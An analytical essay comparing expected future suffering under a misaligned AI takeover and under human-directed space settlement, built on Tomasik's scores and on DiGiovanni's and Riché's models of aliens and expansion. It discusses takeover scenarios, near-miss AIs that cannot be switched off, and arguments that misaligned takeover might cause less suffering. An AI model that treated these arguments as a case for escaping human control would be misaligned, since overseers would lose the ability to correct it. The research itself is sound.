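Polls on space mostly ask Americans about exploration. CBS News (2025) surveyed 2,394 US adults and found that 65 percent favored sending astronauts to explore Mars, including 75 percent of those under 30 and 56 percent of those 65 or older. But when Pew Research Center (2023) asked 10,329 adults what NASA should do, relatively few gave top priority to sending people to the Moon or Mars, and watching for dangerous asteroids ranked first. Ipsos' *Americans express pride in U.S. space program* (2026) found that 59 percent considered a Mars landing important, compared with 90 percent for monitoring Earth's climate, weather and disasters.

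Fewer people want to go themselves. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether they would take a free trip around Earth, and 34 percent said yes, down from 45 percent in 2022. A third of American voters is still tens of millions of people, far more than a first settlement would need. But moving away for good is much less attractive than a short free trip, so the number of willing settlers is probably much lower.

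None of these questions is about whether humanity should fill other galaxies. Opinion can also change a great deal within one lifetime. Edwards-Levy's *What nearly 80 years of polls say about US attitudes on space* reports that 39 percent thought the Moon landing had been worth the cost in a 1970 poll, while 62 percent thought sending people into space was worth the cost in an April 2026 poll.

Governments have funded space programmes without broad public support. The Conversation notes that for much of the 1960s most Americans thought Apollo was not worth its budget, and that human spaceflight still gets most US civilian space funding despite only moderate support. This fits the earlier argument that a determined minority could decide how far a civilization expands.

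### What the Outer Space Treaty allows

The main law on activity in space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which 115 countries have joined. It forbids any country to claim the Moon, a planet or any other part of space as its territory, even by occupying it. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

The same treaty allows all countries to explore and use space. It sets no limit on how many satellites, mines or computers they may build, and it leaves unclear whether a company owns the material it digs up. A country could therefore send probes to every reachable galaxy without breaking the ban on territorial claims.

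Any party can also leave the treaty with a year's notice. The law might affect who owns distant settlements as long as governments respect it, but it is far too weak to keep a civilization at home for millions of years. An AI that had overthrown those governments would have even less reason to obey it.

### Computers in orbit

Companies already plan to put AI computers in space. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a design for groups of solar-powered satellites that carry its AI chips and exchange data by laser. Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* explains that space is appealing because a solar panel in the right orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on Earth, with almost no interruption. Google plans to launch two prototypes with the satellite company Planet by early 2027. Google's chief executive, Sundar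 Pichai, expects data centers in space to seem fairly normal in a decade or so (Quartz, 2026).

In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million data-center satellites. There are now 16,910 satellites in orbit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026). In the filing, quoted by Fortune (2026), SpaceX calls the project a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses the full power of its star. The commission has accepted the application for review, as Ex Terra JSC's *SpaceX Files Application for Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center System* reports.

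A million satellites with 100 kilowatts of solar power each would use about one part in four quadrillion of the Sun's output. The system would have to double about 52 times to capture all of that output.

The plans offer some evidence about the conversion rate, c. The first large industry that humans build in space may consist almost entirely of computers, and it would not require anyone to live there. If later projects follow the same pattern, a human-directed civilization could turn much of what it captures into computation even if few people want to leave Earth.

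Present AI systems and space programmes provide much less evidence about how far expansion would go. A data center in Earth orbit can respond to a customer in a fraction of a second, while one at the nearest star beyond the Sun would take more than eight years. The commercial motive therefore weakens long before the edge of the solar system, and anyone who goes farther will need a different reason.

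## Itemised guesses at how much suffering each future contains

Nobody can measure how many programs in a universe full of computers would suffer, so people who compare the two futures list the ways suffering might arise in each and guess how much each item would add. The totals are unreliable, but the lists show what a person would have to believe to think one future worse than the other.

### Where the suffering could come from

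A controller would need machines to build things around billions of stars, and some of them might suffer. Tomasik thinks that robots could feel something like stress or fear when things go wrong if they explore and avoid danger using roughly the same algorithms as animals. An AI could switch off a robot's fear so that it sacrifices itself without hesitating, but the robot might still feel anguish because its destruction would set back the AI's plans.

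The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested that a superintelligence might do better without consciousness. In humans, consciousness is associated with unfamiliar tasks that need attention, and an experienced driver needs little consciousness on a familiar road. A machine that had already mastered every task might not need consciousness at all. Tomasik finds this argument fairly convincing for paperclip factories, at least once they are built.

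Sotala and Gloor point out that much depends on how simple a program can be and still suffer. If a basic learning algorithm is enough, an AI that doesn't care about suffering would probably run enormous numbers of programs that suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, few of the AI's worker programs might suffer.

Research is another possible source of suffering. An AI could simulate evolution on many different planets to learn what kinds of aliens it might meet. Tomasik doubts that it could do this exactly, because simulating how a single protein folds already takes a computer with far more atoms than the protein. An exact simulation of a planet might need a computer at least as big as the planet, so even an AI with billions of planets could run only billions of such simulations. It would more likely model the rocks and weather roughly and living things in more detail.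 That would let it simulate many more worlds, and the living things it modeled in most detail would be the most likely to suffer.

Scientists might also study minds that never evolved anywhere. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik imagines scientists running decillions (a decillion is 10³³) of learning programs that are self-aware enough to feel pain. Some game-playing programs choose a move by playing out many possible continuations, and an AI preparing for war could simulate battles in the same way. If the simulated soldiers were realistic enough to predict what real ones would do, they might also be able to suffer.

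People might run other simulations because they enjoy them or think them valuable. They could fight conscious monsters in video games, keep simulated pets or recreate a rainforest in which most animals die soon after birth. Some suffering might be accidental and unnoticed, such as that of insects eaten by spiders on the ceiling of a room where simulated people are having a party. Settlers could also take living animals to other planets. Tomasik thinks digital minds may make this less important, because they don't need habitable planets and should arrive long before anyone could finish making a planet habitable.

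Some people would cause suffering on purpose. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* considers minds designed for extreme misery, which someone might create out of sadism or for strategic reasons. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future people to spend far more on creating happy minds than miserable ones. This is reassuring if happiness can make up for misery, but even a small share of a galaxy's resources would be enough for a vast amount of torture.

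### Near misses

An AI could also cause suffering because it had learned human values almost correctly. Suppose its designers want it to fill space with happy simulated people, and the AI saves computing power by leaving out some detail. The simulated people might then develop mental disorders, or go mad in surroundings human minds didn't evolve to cope with. If nobody could switch the AI off, it might go on making such people for billions of years.

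A paperclip maximizer is very unlikely to make this mistake, because its goal involves nothing like a person. An AI that humans still control is also fairly safe, since somebody should notice the problem and fix it. Tomasik therefore thinks the danger may be greatest when alignment research is good enough to give an AI roughly human goals but not good enough to keep humans in charge.

If so, better alignment research could make this kind of suffering more likely at first and less likely later. For example, suppose bad alignment methods lead to takeover 80 percent of the time and only 1 percent of those takeovers are near misses, so the chance of a near miss is 0.8 percent. Better methods might reduce the chance of takeover to 40 percent but make 10 percent of takeovers near misses, which raises the chance of a near miss to 4 percent. With very good methods, takeover might happen 2 percent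 of the time, and even if half of those takeovers were near misses, the chance of a near miss would fall to 1 percent. These numbers are invented, and the rise disappears if near misses are rare among takeovers at every stage.

There may also be more ways to create suffering by accident than to create a good life. DiGiovanni notes that many people think a good future needs several things at once, such as happiness, real relationships, freedom and variety. An AI that provided only some of them might create little that these people value. A terrible future seems to need much less, since a world with only intense pain would already be terrible. An AI that only partly copied human values could therefore lose most of the good while still producing much of the bad.

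### Tomasik's scores

Tomasik scored each of these sources in arbitrary units, with suffering as a negative number, and called the scores "made-up". One list is for a typical "rogue AI", which corresponds to the misaligned AI, and the other is for a "human-inspired AI", which corresponds to the human-directed civilization. Tomasik gave no totals, so the last row adds up each column.

| Source | Misaligned AI | Human-directed civilization |
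|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and other research | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | none listed |
| Wild animals that people insist on preserving | none listed | −0.2 |
| Simulations of nature | none listed | −3 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | none listed | −100 |
| Sadists with computers | none listed | −15 |
| Making the physical universe bigger | −100 | −70 |
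| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | none listed | +50 |
| Sum | −210 | −228.2 |

The guess for suffering subroutines is higher for the human-directed future, even though people might design their programs more kindly. Human goals are more varied than making paperclips, so they could require more kinds of intelligent programs. Many of these goals, such as creating simulated lives, also require computers to run continuously, whereas paperclips need no computation once they are made.

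The guess for experiments, by contrast, is worse for the misaligned AI (−80) than for humans (−60). The AI might study minds without any digital equivalent of anesthesia. It might also need a great many detailed simulations, because brains and ecosystems may be too complicated to predict with shortcuts, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. Humans would probably try to limit the pain, as some laboratories already do with animals.

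Tomasik scores strange projects only for the misaligned AI, giving them −10 with a question mark. His example is an AI that uses all its resources to search for a button that would give it astronomically more of what it wants. Most such projects would involve little suffering, but a few might require huge numbers of painful simulations. Humans might pursue similar projects, and theirs could be worse because humans are more interested in minds like their own.

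The −100 for simulations that people value is the largest item on the human side. Tomasik does not expect most of these simulations to contain intense suffering, but there could be so many that even a small share with horrific experiences would add up to a great deal. Sadists add another −15, since humans are both kinder and crueler than most AIs would be.

Wild animals and simulations of nature together come to only −3.2. This is surprising, because nature might be the one thing people would refuse to make less cruel, and Tomasik worries a lot about wild animals elsewhere. The low score makes sense if computers could support far more minds than planets full of animals, and if few people would want to fill those computers with simulated wilderness.

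The entries for making the universe bigger cover unforeseeable discoveries. An AI might find a way to create more space and matter, or to make the universe last longer or hold vastly more computation. Tomasik thinks humans would probably want to do this too, but some might object if it meant repeating something like the Holocaust in new parts of the cosmos. Humans also get +50 for discovering ways to reduce suffering that we can't imagine now and that wouldn't also make new kinds of suffering possible.

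### How much the scores depend on a few entries

By these estimates, the human future contains about 9 percent more suffering than the AI's. Tomasik says the analysis has "huge error bars", so a difference that small is meaningless. It is still useful to see how changing the least certain entries affects the result.

| Change to the scores | Misaligned AI | Human-directed civilization | Human total ÷ AI total |
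|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −210 | −228.2 | 1.09 |
| Leave out making the universe bigger | −110 | −158.2 | 1.44 |
| Leave out the +50 | −210 | −278.2 | 1.32 |
| Leave out both | −110 | −208.2 | 1.89 |
| The AI wants less of something | −60 | −228.2 | 3.80 |

The last row is for an AI with a minimizing goal, such as eliminating cancer. A smaller universe would serve that goal, so Tomasik changes the AI's −100 to about +50, assuming that shrinking the universe is half as easy as expanding it. This change reduces the AI's total by more than two thirds. If a quarter of misaligned AIs were minimizers, their average score would be −172.5.

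All of these changes make the human future look worse relative to the AI's, but others do the opposite. If simulations that people value scored −80 instead of −100, the human total would be −208.2 and the AI's future would be slightly worse than the human one. Changing the AI's score for experiments from −80 to −100 would also reverse the order. Nobody has evidence to show whether either entry should be −80 or −100.

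Near misses could matter even more, and neither list includes them. Suppose a near miss is ten times as bad as an ordinary takeover, with a score of −2,100. If only 1 percent of takeovers were near misses, the average for misaligned AI would be −228.9, slightly worse than the human total. At 10 percent it would be −399. Someone who expects near misses to be common could accept every score in Tomasik's lists and still think an AI takeover would cause much more suffering than a human-directed future.

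The errors are also unlikely to cancel out, because many entries depend on the same unknown facts. If computer programs cannot suffer, most of the suffering in both columns disappears, leaving mainly that of living animals. If even very simple programs can suffer, the entries for subroutines could be thousands of times too small, and whichever controller ran more software would probably have the worse future. Either discovery would change the comparison more than careful adjustments to the individual scores.

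The lists are more useful for seeing which questions matter. Experiments and making the universe bigger account for 180 of the AI's 210 points. On the human side, those two items and the simulations that people value account for 230 of the 278.2 points of suffering before the +50. If the scores are even roughly right, someone trying to reduce future suffering should worry much more about how people treat simulated minds than about whether people take wildlife to other planets.

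### The scores already include scale

Tomasik's numbers are guesses at the total suffering in each future, so they already reflect how many computers each controller would run. Simulations that people value score −100 mainly because there could be so many of them. The scores therefore can't be used as suffering fractions (f), which measure suffering per unit of computation.

Converting the suffering totals into suffering per operation requires another guess, about how much computation each civilization runs. With the totals held fixed, if the humans run ten times as much computation as the AI, the AI's computers contain about nine times as much suffering per operation. If the AI runs ten times as much, the humans' computers contain about eleven times as much per operation.

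Using 210 and 228.2 as suffering fractions and then multiplying them by the number of galaxies each controller reaches would count scale twice. The entries for making the universe bigger would be a further problem, since they are guesses about scale and have little to do with how bad conditions are inside the computers. The scores seem to assume that the controller expands, because Tomasik introduces the lists by asking what a paperclip maximizer would do with all the space it could reach. Multiplying them by the expansion probability (p) might therefore be reasonable.

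### The chance that settling space increases suffering

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik estimates a 70 percent chance that space colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents. The estimate counts only suffering, not happiness. It compares human colonization with no colonization, so it leaves open whether a misaligned AI would be better or worse.

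The other 30 percent covers futures in which settlers prevent more suffering than they cause. They might find and help wild animals on other planets, which the philosopher David Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions". They might also persuade alien civilizations to stop running cruel simulations.

Tomasik has several doubts about rescue missions. Nobody has found life on another planet, and most alien life, if it exists, may be bacteria or plants. Environmentalists might want to leave alien habitats alone, and others might not want to pay for the missions unless they could mine the planets. Settlers could also spread life to many planets that have none.

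Tomasik expects space settlement to increase suffering even if every planet within reach has suffering animals and the settlers rescue them all, because life on a planet uses so little of its star's energy. Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If settlers ended all suffering on a planet like Earth and used the rest of the star's light for computers, the total would still double even if the computers contained only a billionth as much suffering per unit of sunlight as the wild animals had.

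This argument is strong if most of the computers run minds that can suffer at least a little. It fails if people learn to build minds that never suffer, or mostly run programs that feel nothing. The 30 percent has to include those possibilities as well as any rescues. The guess also covers only whether suffering would rise or fall, not by how much. That matters because a 70 percent chance of a tiny increase would be much less worrying than a 10 percent chance of an enormous one.

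The same essay reaches no firm conclusion about misaligned AI. Tomasik thinks a paperclip-maximizing AI would presumably be less humane than one that shares human values, so some such AIs could cause much more suffering. Others could cause less, especially those with minimizing goals. In one worked example, Tomasik supposes that an AI takeover would cause twice as much suffering as settlement guided by human values, but the two lists assign slightly less suffering to the AI than to the humans. The example and the lists are only illustrations, and since they disagree, neither should count for much as a forecast.

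### Whether human control would reduce suffering

DiGiovanni wrote in 2021 that misaligned AIs would plausibly cause slightly less suffering than humans, and called this judgment very tentative. The judgment is consistent with the sums of Tomasik's scores but isn't independent support for them, because DiGiovanni refers readers to the essay that contains the lists.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, by contrast, argue that human settlement of space would probably be better than settlement by anyone else, including an uncontrolled AI. Their main reason is that our values probably depend on human culture and the structure of human brains, so our descendants are more likely than other civilizations to want what we would want if we had time to think it over.

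They think this should matter most to people who expect human settlement to be bad. Even if it would cause terrible suffering, the alternatives might be worse, and preventing human extinction would then look less harmful than it did at first. This holds only if extinction makes another civilization likely to settle the same space. An AI takeover meets that condition, since the AI itself would probably settle it.

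Their argument is stronger for people who care about happiness and suffering equally than for those who care mainly about suffering. Most possible goals are neither ours nor the opposite of ours, and an AI with an unrelated goal would have little reason to create happy or tormented minds. Suppose a human civilization uses 40 percent of its computers for happy minds, 1 percent for tormented minds and the rest for ordinary work, while an AI uses all of its computers for ordinary work. Unless that work involves a lot of suffering, the AI's future contains less suffering and almost no happiness. A classical utilitarian would clearly prefer the human future, but someone who cares mainly about suffering might prefer the AI's.

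The ratio of 40 to 1 in this example comes from Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate of how much effort future people would put into good aims compared with harmful ones. DiGiovanni thinks 10 to 1 is the most anyone should assume, which would mean that 4 percent of the computers run tormented minds. People who mean well could add to the suffering by spreading life, a danger DiGiovanni also sees in AIs with human values.

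An AI's indifference can also greatly increase the suffering involved in ordinary work. Humans might pay a little more for software that doesn't suffer, as some now do for free-range eggs. A misaligned AI would use such software only if that helped with its goals. Human control therefore probably reduces total suffering if most of it would come from ordinary work, but could increase it if most would come from simulated lives.

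### Whether an AI civilization could be good

Some writers think a misaligned AI's civilization might have value of its own. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers an AI a "good successor" if handing it the universe would be better than a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction counts as zero, a good successor's future has to be worth more than 90 percent as much as an aligned AI's. Someone with a strongly suffering-focused view might prefer extinction to the aligned AI's future, and could get a very different answer.

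Christiano guesses that misaligned AIs pursuing their own goals might recover about 25 percent of the value lost by failing to align them, but says more thought could move this to zero or above 90 percent. He warns against treating AIs as if they were our children, because they might be more like a soft-drink company that spreads through the universe and maximizes some strange version of profit. He adds that an AI could deserve kind treatment even if no one should want it to achieve its goals.

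The 25 percent figure is compatible with very different amounts of suffering. Suppose an aligned AI's future is worth 100 units. One misaligned AI creates 25 units of happiness and no suffering, while another creates 30 units of happiness and 5 of suffering. If happiness and suffering count equally, both misaligned futures are worth 25. If suffering counts ten times as much, the first is still worth 25 but the second is worth −20.

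Barnett is more hopeful about AI civilizations and sees no strong reason for a utilitarian to expect an aligned future to contain more valuable experiences than a misaligned one. Consciousness seems to have evolved independently in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was probably a very simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If so, it may appear in many kinds of advanced minds. This is some evidence about AI, but octopuses and humans both had to find food and avoid injury with a body made of cells, and an AI might face quite different pressures.

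Barnett also doubts that humans would set out to create conscious minds. Few people are total utilitarians, and most of the animals people breed today are raised for food. Even if humans stayed in control, the design of most working programs would probably depend on what was cheapest. Humans and misaligned AIs would both use whichever programs did a job better, whether or not they were conscious.

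If this is right, the suffering fractions for ordinary work should be similar in both futures. Tomasik's scores of −20 and −30 for subroutines would then mostly reflect how much work each controller does. Humans might spend some money on kinder programs, but concern for farm animals has not stopped people from raising tens of billions of them a year.

Nate Soares, who helped prove one of the theorems about power-seeking AI, disagrees with Barnett. He thinks consciousness arose through accidents of human evolution and that not every powerful mind needs it. To show that planning can occur without feeling, he imagines a time machine that tries random actions and resets the world whenever the result is not full of paperclips. It would eventually produce factories, defenses and spaceships without thinking. Nobody could build such a machine, so the example shows only that consciousness isn't logically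 necessary. A real AI has to learn and plan with limited computing power, and the same conditions may have led to consciousness in animals.

Soares sorted possible futures into seven kinds, from "strong utopia" to "strong dystopia", and gave odds for each, describing them all as unstable and off-the-cuff. Two of the middle categories are futures of little value, one with many conscious minds and the other with hardly any. Soares is highly confident that a misaligned AI would lead to the one with hardly any. A "weak dystopia" is worse than an empty universe but not close to the worst possible future.

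Soares and someone who replied to him both think a misaligned AI would most likely leave the universe almost without consciousness. The person who replied gave this outcome 60 percent, a future with many conscious minds but little value 10 percent, and a weak dystopia 30 percent. But expected suffering depends mainly on the chance of a dystopia. Soares writes "~0" for any chance below half a percent. If two people agree on how bad a dystopia would be, but one gives it a 0.4 percent chance and the other 30 percent, the second expects 75 times as much suffering from it.

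The seven categories also rank futures by overall value, not by how much suffering they contain. The mostly happy future in Althaus and Gloor's example could count as a utopia, yet with 10²⁵ unhappy individuals it would contain far more suffering than a universe of paperclips with nobody in it. Someone with a suffering-focused view would need to know how many miserable minds each category allows, as well as its odds.

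The person who gave dystopia 30 percent was worried about near misses. Developers train AIs to predict what humans write and do, so a misaligned AI might pursue something that resembles human life but lacks what makes it good. A defender of Soares's view replied that, among arrangements of matter that resemble human life in the ways an AI learns about, far more would be unconscious than conscious. An AI whose goal was human-like text, for example, could fill the universe with text and never create a person.

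Barnett uses the same fact about training to argue that misaligned AIs may not be so alien. An AI that learns from human writing will pick up human ideas about what is valuable, and Barnett expects these to shape its goals even if it doesn't adopt our preferences exactly. This makes a misaligned AI more likely to care about conscious minds and create them. It also makes near misses more likely, because an AI would fill galaxies with badly made people only if it wanted something like people.

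## Published models that combine reach, suffering and control

Three published models combine guesses about suffering with the chance that each controller ends up in charge. All three also allow for aliens, who may settle galaxies that nobody from Earth does. The models mainly address whether human survival makes the future better or worse, but the same arithmetic can be used to compare a misaligned AI with a human-directed civilization.

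### Settling space before aliens do

Tomasik imagines that aliens might settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. He scores the suffering from their settlement at −1 and from settlement guided by human values at −0.5, or half as much. One reason to expect humans to be kinder is that we seem much more empathetic than the average animal on Earth, though any species that builds spaceships may need some of the same empathy. Tomasik also concedes that humans could cause more suffering than aliens, because the minds humans run on computers would be more like ours and so may be more likely to suffer.

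If humans keep control, settling the region from Earth causes less suffering than staying home when there is more than a 50 percent chance that aliens would settle it if Earth's descendants did not.

Humans may not keep control, however. A misaligned AI could take over, or competition could gradually eliminate humane values. Tomasik assumes a 50 percent chance that humane values lose control, and suspects that the true figure is higher because ruling powers on Earth have been overthrown so often. Let H be the score for settlement by a misaligned AI. If aliens lose control to their own AIs just as often, the expected scores are

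settlement from Earth = 0.5 × H + 0.5 × (−0.5)

staying home = P × (0.5 × H + 0.5 × (−1))

Settlement from Earth is better if its score is higher. Doubling both sides gives

H − 0.5 > P × (H − 1)

H is zero or negative, so H − 1 is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality:

P > (H − 0.5) ÷ (H − 1)

| H | Suffering caused by the AI | Break-even chance of aliens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 50% |
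| −1 | As much as aliens who keep control | 75% |
| −10 | Ten times as much | 95.5% |

A worse AI makes settlement from Earth harder to justify because it makes human kindness less important. At H = −10, settlement from Earth scores −5.25 on average and settlement by aliens scores −5.5. Settlement from Earth is less than 5 percent better, so it is preferable only if aliens would almost certainly come otherwise. Tomasik thinks it would be hard to put that probability above 75 percent, because we know so little about why we see no aliens.

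The AI's reach affects the result through H, which measures total suffering. Suppose the AI and the aliens turn the same share of their resources into computers, with the same suffering per unit of computation, but the AI launches at 99 percent of light speed and the aliens at 50 percent. With single launches, the AI reaches 36 times as many galaxies, so H is −36 and the break-even chance of aliens rises to 98.6 percent. If the AI's computers contained a hundredth as much suffering per unit of computation, H would be −0.36 and the break-even chance would fall to 63 percent. An AI that expanded only half the time would have half the H of one that always did.

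In the model, a misaligned AI causes more suffering than humans if H is below −0.5. The likelihood of aliens doesn't affect this comparison, because the model assumes that both the AI and humans would leave the aliens nothing.

When AI is very bad, the result depends heavily on the assumption that aliens lose control as often as we do. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* raises the possibility that humans are worse at coordinating than intelligent ants would be, and so more likely to build an AI they can't control. If H is −10 and aliens lose control 40 percent of the time, their settlement scores −4.6 on average, which is better than Earth's −5.25 even if the aliens are certain to come. If they lose control 60 percent of the time, the break-even chance of their coming falls from 95.5 to 82 percent.

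### How much worse the alternative has to be

DiGiovanni reduces the question of extinction to a single inequality. Suppose settlement by non-humans would cause x times as much suffering as settlement by humans. P is now the chance that any non-humans, including species that evolve later on Earth, settle space after human extinction. (DiGiovanni writes it as p, the letter used above for the expansion probability.) If human settlement causes one unit of suffering, extinction leads to P × x units on average. Preventing extinction therefore reduces suffering only if

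x > 1 ÷ P

If the chance of settlement by aliens is about 50 percent, as MacAskill estimates, non-humans would have to cause more than twice as much suffering as humans. If the chance is 10 percent, they would have to cause more than ten times as much. Tomasik's formula is a special case in which x is (1 − H) ÷ (0.5 − H). If misaligned AI causes no suffering, H is 0 and x is 2. If H is −10, x is 1.05.

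DiGiovanni notes that this condition is slightly too easy to meet, because non-humans would start later and reach less of the universe. Another species on Earth would presumably need millions of years to build a civilization, and aliens might arrive billions of years from now. By Ord's figures, a billion-year delay reduces the number of reachable galaxies by about 20 percent, which would raise the required x to 1.25 ÷ P.

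The evidence about x comes from one species. Humans have extended moral concern from their own tribes to strangers and, to some extent, to animals. They have also committed genocide, built factory farms and shown an unusual amount of planned aggression for a primate. DiGiovanni doubts that this record, or anything else we know, supports the claim that x is above 1 ÷ P.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, whose argument DiGiovanni is answering, give a formula from which one can calculate x. They expect a non-human civilization to have a worse ratio of good to bad than a human one, and also to produce less of both. Suppose a human future contains b units of happiness for each unit of suffering. If the non-human ratio is d times as high, and the total of happiness and suffering is g times as large, then for someone who counts only suffering

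x = g × (1 + b) ÷ (1 + d × b)

For example, a human future might contain 40 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, while a non-human future has half that ratio of happiness to suffering, 20 to 1. If happiness and suffering add up to the same total in both futures, the non-human one contains 1.95 units of suffering, and preventing extinction reduces suffering if P is above 51 percent. If the non-human total is a tenth as large, that future contains about 0.2 units of suffering, and preventing extinction does not reduce suffering at any value of P.

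Brauner and Grosse-Holz are right that pessimists should be less negative about preventing extinction because others might settle space. But for someone who counts only suffering, extinction causes more suffering than survival only if x is above 1 ÷ P.

The same test works for an AI takeover if one ignores aliens and assumes that humans would certainly expand. The alternative to human settlement is then the AI, and P is the probability that it expands. If the AI is certain to expand, preventing the takeover reduces suffering whenever x is above 1. If it has a 50% chance of expanding, x has to be above 2. An AI that runs three times as much computation as humans, with half as much suffering per unit, has an x of 1.5, so preventing its takeover would reduce suffering only if its chance of expanding were above two thirds.

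### A model in which aliens recover most of the value

*Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis* (Riché 2025) estimates how much value would be lost if no civilization from Earth ever settled space. Other civilizations might settle some of the space that one from Earth would have, so the loss depends on how much of it they would take and how well they would use it.

Riché estimates that they would take 84 percent. This is the replacement rate, r. He assumes that they would create 90 percent as much value as Earth's civilization from the same resources, which gives

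0.84 × 0.90 = 0.756

or about 75 percent. If Earth's civilization never expanded, only about a quarter of the value it would have created would disappear.

The 90 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. Riché's best guess is 95 to 99 percent, mainly because nobody can predict what any civilization will do with a galaxy, so the expected values are close. The actual values could still be very different. His 80 percent interval runs from 0.25 to 2, which would put the recovered share anywhere from 21 to 168 percent, and a share above 100 percent would mean that the universe is better off if Earth's civilization doesn't expand into space.

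Riché then assigns probabilities to the outcomes on Earth. Aligned AI always leads to expansion, and misaligned AI does so half the time, partly because some AIs might destroy humanity and then fail to survive. In the optimistic scenario, alignment has a 50 percent chance of success, so there are three outcomes:

- Aligned expansion has a 50 percent chance and a value of 1.
- Misaligned expansion has a 25 percent chance and a value of 0.
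- No expansion from Earth has a 25 percent chance, and aliens then create a value of 0.5.

Two out of three expansions from Earth are aligned, so their average value is two thirds. The aliens' value of 0.5 is 75 percent of that. Riché in effect assumes that aliens fail at alignment about as often as we do.

The model compares four idealized ways of spending effort:

1. Work against nuclear war and engineered pandemics makes expansion from Earth more likely, without changing the share of expansions that are aligned.
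2. "Plan B" work makes a misaligned AI less likely to expand.
3. Targeted alignment work replaces misaligned expansion with aligned expansion, without making expansion more likely overall.
4. AI safety work as Riché thinks people currently do it splits its effort equally between making expansion more likely and making it more often aligned.

Each of these moves probability from one outcome to another, so its value per unit of probability is the difference between the two outcomes. In the optimistic scenario, Riché gets these results:

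| Work | If aliens recover nothing | If aliens recover 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Against nuclear war and pandemics | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Plan B | 0 | 0.50 |
| Targeted alignment work | 1 | 1 |
| Current AI safety work | 0.83 | 0.58 |

Plan B has value only if aliens exist, because a misaligned AI would then take up space that they might have used well. If there are no aliens, a universe run by a misaligned AI is no worse than an empty one. Targeted alignment work keeps its full value because it doesn't change how much space Earth's descendants take.

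Riché also adjusts for the difficulty of changing a probability that is already close to zero or one. After that adjustment, Plan B is worth 56 percent as much as targeted alignment work in the optimistic scenario, and 19 percent as much in a pessimistic scenario where alignment has a 1 percent chance of success. Riché assumes that if alignment is that hard for us, it is hard for aliens too, so there is less reason to save space for them.

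### The decision theory behind the 84 percent

The 84 percent figure depends on which decision theory is used. Under causal decision theory, which counts only the effects that a choice brings about, Riché says that aliens would recover at most 50 percent on one set of estimates and at most 1 percent on another.

Riché's 84 percent figure depends on some form of evidential decision theory, which judges a choice by everything one should expect to be true if one makes it. If the universe is infinite or large enough, exact copies of Earth exist too far away for us to see or reach. Your copies have the same brain and evidence as you, so they will choose whatever you choose. If civilizations are common, there are more copies, and your decision affects more of the universe.

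The value of r can change greatly depending on whether we count the resources of one Earth or of all its copies. Suppose two possibilities are equally likely. In the first, the universe is crowded and contains 1,000 copies of Earth. Each copy's civilization gets a tenth of the region it could reach, and aliens would take 95 percent of that tenth if the civilization did not expand. In the second, the universe is empty except for one Earth, whose civilization gets the whole region, and aliens would take none of it. Then r is about 9 percent if we weight the possibilities by the resources that one Earth gets, and 94 percent if we weight them by the total for all copies.

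The underlying estimates come from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, which revises the earlier model of expanding civilizations by Hanson and colleagues. Its middle set of starting assumptions gives roughly even odds that fewer than one civilization appears, on average, in a volume the size of the observable universe. For a total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, the importance of a possible universe is

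its probability × number of Earth's copies that expand × resources each one gets

Under this rule, a total utilitarian should act as if the chance that Earth is alone in the observable universe were only 0.2 percent.

An average utilitarian, who cares about the average welfare of everyone who exists, gets nearly the opposite answer from the same model. In a crowded universe there are more copies of Earth, but each affects the average less because so many other beings exist, so the two effects largely cancel. An average utilitarian should act as if there were a 70 to 94 percent chance that Earth is alone, depending on the starting assumptions.

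Someone who wants to minimize total suffering adds things up the way a total utilitarian does. If they also accept the decision theory, they should use a high replacement rate, even if they think Earth is quite likely to be alone. Someone who wants to minimize the share of experiences that are miserable has much less reason to use a high rate.

The 84 percent figure is uncertain even for people who accept all of this. Riché estimated it by measuring areas on one of the model's graphs, and a more cautious estimate of how common civilizations are gives 64 percent. Stars would also burn out before aliens reached them, which might lower the 84 percent to about 79. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that a very high chance of war between civilizations would lead even a total utilitarian to act as if Earth were alone, because there is less to gain in a universe where civilizations fight over everything.

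If 84 percent is right, it can be used as P in the two simpler models. DiGiovanni's condition then holds only if non-human settlement causes at least 1.19 times as much suffering as human settlement. In Tomasik's model, settlement from Earth reduces suffering as long as a misaligned AI is no more than about 2.1 times as bad as aliens who keep control.

### Riché's model with suffering counted

Riché scores misaligned expansion at zero, which leaves out any suffering in the AI's computers. Someone who counts only suffering could instead score human-directed expansion at −1 and misaligned expansion at −m, where m is the ratio of the suffering the AI causes to the suffering humans cause. If the AI ran twice as much computation as humans under the same conditions, m would be 2.

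The probabilities are the same as in the optimistic scenario. Aliens cause 75 percent as much suffering as an average expansion from Earth, assuming Riché's similarity in value also holds for suffering. A positive number in the table means the work reduces suffering.

| Work | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against nuclear war and pandemics | −0.17 | −0.25 | −0.33 | −1 |
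| Plan B | −0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 7 |
| Targeted alignment work | −1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Current AI safety work | −0.58 | −0.13 | 0.33 | 4 |

If the AI causes no suffering, every result has the opposite sign from Riché's. Human-directed expansion is then the worst outcome, so the work that created the most value in Riché's results creates the most suffering.

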